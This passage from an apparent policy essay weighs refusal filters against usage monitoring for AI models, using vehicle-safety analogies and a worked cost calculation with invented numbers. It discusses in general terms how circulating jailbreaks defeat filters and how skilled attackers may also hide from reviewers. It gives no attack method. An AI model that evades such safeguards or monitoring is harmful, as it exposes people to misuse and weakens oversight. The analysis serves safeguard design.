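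Rich's most serious objection, at least for AI, is that machines can't apply most laws accurately. A car can compare its speed with the limit, but most crimes depend on intent or on circumstances that a device can't measure, so any barrier will block some lawful acts, miss some unlawful ones, or both. Misuse of AI nearly always depends on intent. In the US, a government-mandated filter might also count as a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before a court has found it unlawful and that courts strongly disfavor.

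Another concern is that barriers make control too cheap. Some scholars argue that freedom depends partly on enforcement being expensive, since governments would otherwise regulate more. Cheng replies that passing a law and rarely enforcing it costs even less, while a barrier takes some work to design. This reply is weaker for AI filters, because a developer that already has a filter can extend it to a new subject by adding to the written rules and retraining. Rich warns that a device installed for one purpose can be used for others. A speed limiter, for example, could also track where people drive. A law requiring filters for weapons should therefore probably list the subjects they may cover, so that officials can't quietly add political speech.

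### A worked comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. A model receives one million requests from honest users and 100 misuse attempts. Each successful misuse does harm H, and each false refusal harms an honest user by c.

A built-in limit stops 95% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest requests. Five misuse attempts still succeed and the limit blocks 5,000 honest requests, so the total cost is 5H + 5,000c, where H is the cost of each successful misuse and c is the cost of each blocked honest request.

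Monitoring deters 30 of the 100 misuse attempts. The developer stops half of the remaining 70 in time, so 35 succeed. It also wrongly bans 50 honest users, and each ban costs 20 times as much as a false refusal. The total cost is therefore 35H + 1,000c, where H is the harm from one successful attempt and c is the cost of one false refusal.

The limit prevents 30 more misuses than monitoring but costs honest users 4,000c more, where c is the cost of one false refusal. It is therefore better when H, the harm from one misuse, is greater than about 133c. If a false refusal wastes $2 of someone's time, the limit is better when a misuse does more than about $267 of harm.

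That threshold depends heavily on how common misuse is. If there were one misuse attempt per million honest requests instead of 100, and the number of wrongful bans stayed the same, H would have to exceed about 13,300c, or $26,700. This is a reason to use limits against rare misuse only when that misuse would be very harmful.

Under Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the limit is better than no safeguard if the value ratio multiplied by the targetedness ratio is above 1. The value ratio is 100 divided by a million, multiplied by H/c. The targetedness ratio is 95% divided by 0.5%, or 190. Their product is 0.019H/c, which is above 1 when H is greater than about 53c. If H is 100c, the limit is therefore better than no safeguard, but monitoring is better still.

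Now suppose someone publishes a jailbreak, and the limit stops only 50% of attempts. The limit's cost rises to 50H + 5,000c, and monitoring is better no matter how large H is. Even for the most harmful misuse, the limit has to stop more than 65% of attempts to do better than monitoring alone.

But the developer can repair the filter. If H is 1,000c, the limit is still better than monitoring as long as the jailbreak works less than about 58% of the time. A developer that usually fixes jailbreaks within days could therefore rely on limits even if attackers keep finding new ones, but a jailbreak keeps working on an open-weight model that has already been downloaded.

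The developer could also use both safeguards. If they work independently, monitoring deters 30 of the 100 attempts, the limit stops 95% of the remaining 70, and monitoring stops half of the rest in time, so fewer than two attempts succeed. The table shows the totals when H is 1,000c.

| Policy | Successful misuses | Cost to honest users | Total cost | Total cost with a shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
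| No safeguard | 100 | 0 | 100,000c | 100,000c |
| Limit | 5 | 5,000c | 10,000c | 55,000c |
| Monitoring | 35 | 1,000c | 36,000c | 36,000c |
| Both | 1.75 | 6,000c | 7,750c | 23,500c |

Adding monitoring to a working limit saves only 2,250c, but it saves 31,500c when the jailbreak is circulating, so most of its value comes from protecting against the limit's failure. For less harmful misuse, that protection doesn't justify the extra wrongful bans. With these numbers, the cheapest policy is no safeguard when H is below about 15c, monitoring alone up to 133c, the limit alone up to about 308c, and both above that.

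In practice, the two safeguards wouldn't be independent. Someone skilled enough to get past a filter may also be good at hiding from reviewers, so the combination could be weaker than the table indicates. It could also be stronger, because failed attempts may expose an attacker.

Blocked requests are weaker evidence of guilt than they may seem. Rich points out that people who know a barrier exists can stop being careful, because they trust it to block anything illegal. A student who expects the model to refuse dangerous questions may ask one without thinking much about it. A developer should therefore be slow to ban someone for a single blocked request.

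The calculation also treats every misuse as equally harmful. If the attackers who get past the limit are the most capable ones, the five successes could do more damage than the 95 failures would have done. It assumes that false refusals fall evenly across users, but a virologist could lose a whole day's work to blocked requests, which is much more than the few minutes assumed in c.

Finally, H should include only the harm that the safeguard can prevent. If a blocked attacker could do 80% as much damage with an open-weight model, only the remaining 20% counts. An H of 1,000c then falls to 200c, and with these numbers the limit alone is cheaper than using both.

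### How far the vehicle evidence applies

Vehicle studies are more useful for predicting how ordinary people react to safeguards than for predicting what attackers do, partly because most drivers aren't determined to defeat the device. The 9% override rate in the UK trials, for example, doesn't predict how often attackers will get past a filter, since an attacker has no use for a model that refuses to help. Convicted drunk drivers are a closer comparison to attackers, and most of them avoid getting an interlock at all.

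Jailbreaks are also easier to copy than ways of disabling a device in a car. In 1974, each owner who wanted to disable the seat-belt interlock had to unplug a sensor or pay someone to do it. A jailbreak takes work to find, but then anyone can use it. If one person spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the search took only six minutes per user. A limit can therefore fail for everyone at once. The developer can also repair it for everyone at once by updating the filter on its own servers, whereas a carmaker would have to recall millions of cars.

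Cars have license plates and drivers have licenses, so a camera can usually lead the police to a vehicle's owner. Many AI accounts cannot be reliably traced to a real person. Monitoring AI use will therefore probably achieve less than speed cameras have, except where the developer has checked users' identities.

The penalties also differ. South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program could send people to jail, so its success is no reason to expect a similar effect from the threat of losing an account. An AI developer might detect some kinds of misuse as reliably as the program detected drinking, but in Becker's terms the penalty could still be too small to deter them.

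The largest difference is how much harm one failure can do. A speeding driver may kill several people, but the total number of deaths depends on millions of trips, so a limiter that reduces serious speeding by 64% can do a lot of good even though much speeding continues. Fraud with AI is similar, since stopping two-thirds of it would prevent a large share of the losses. With biological weapons, most attempts may fail, but one could kill thousands, so a similar reduction in attempts would still leave a serious risk.
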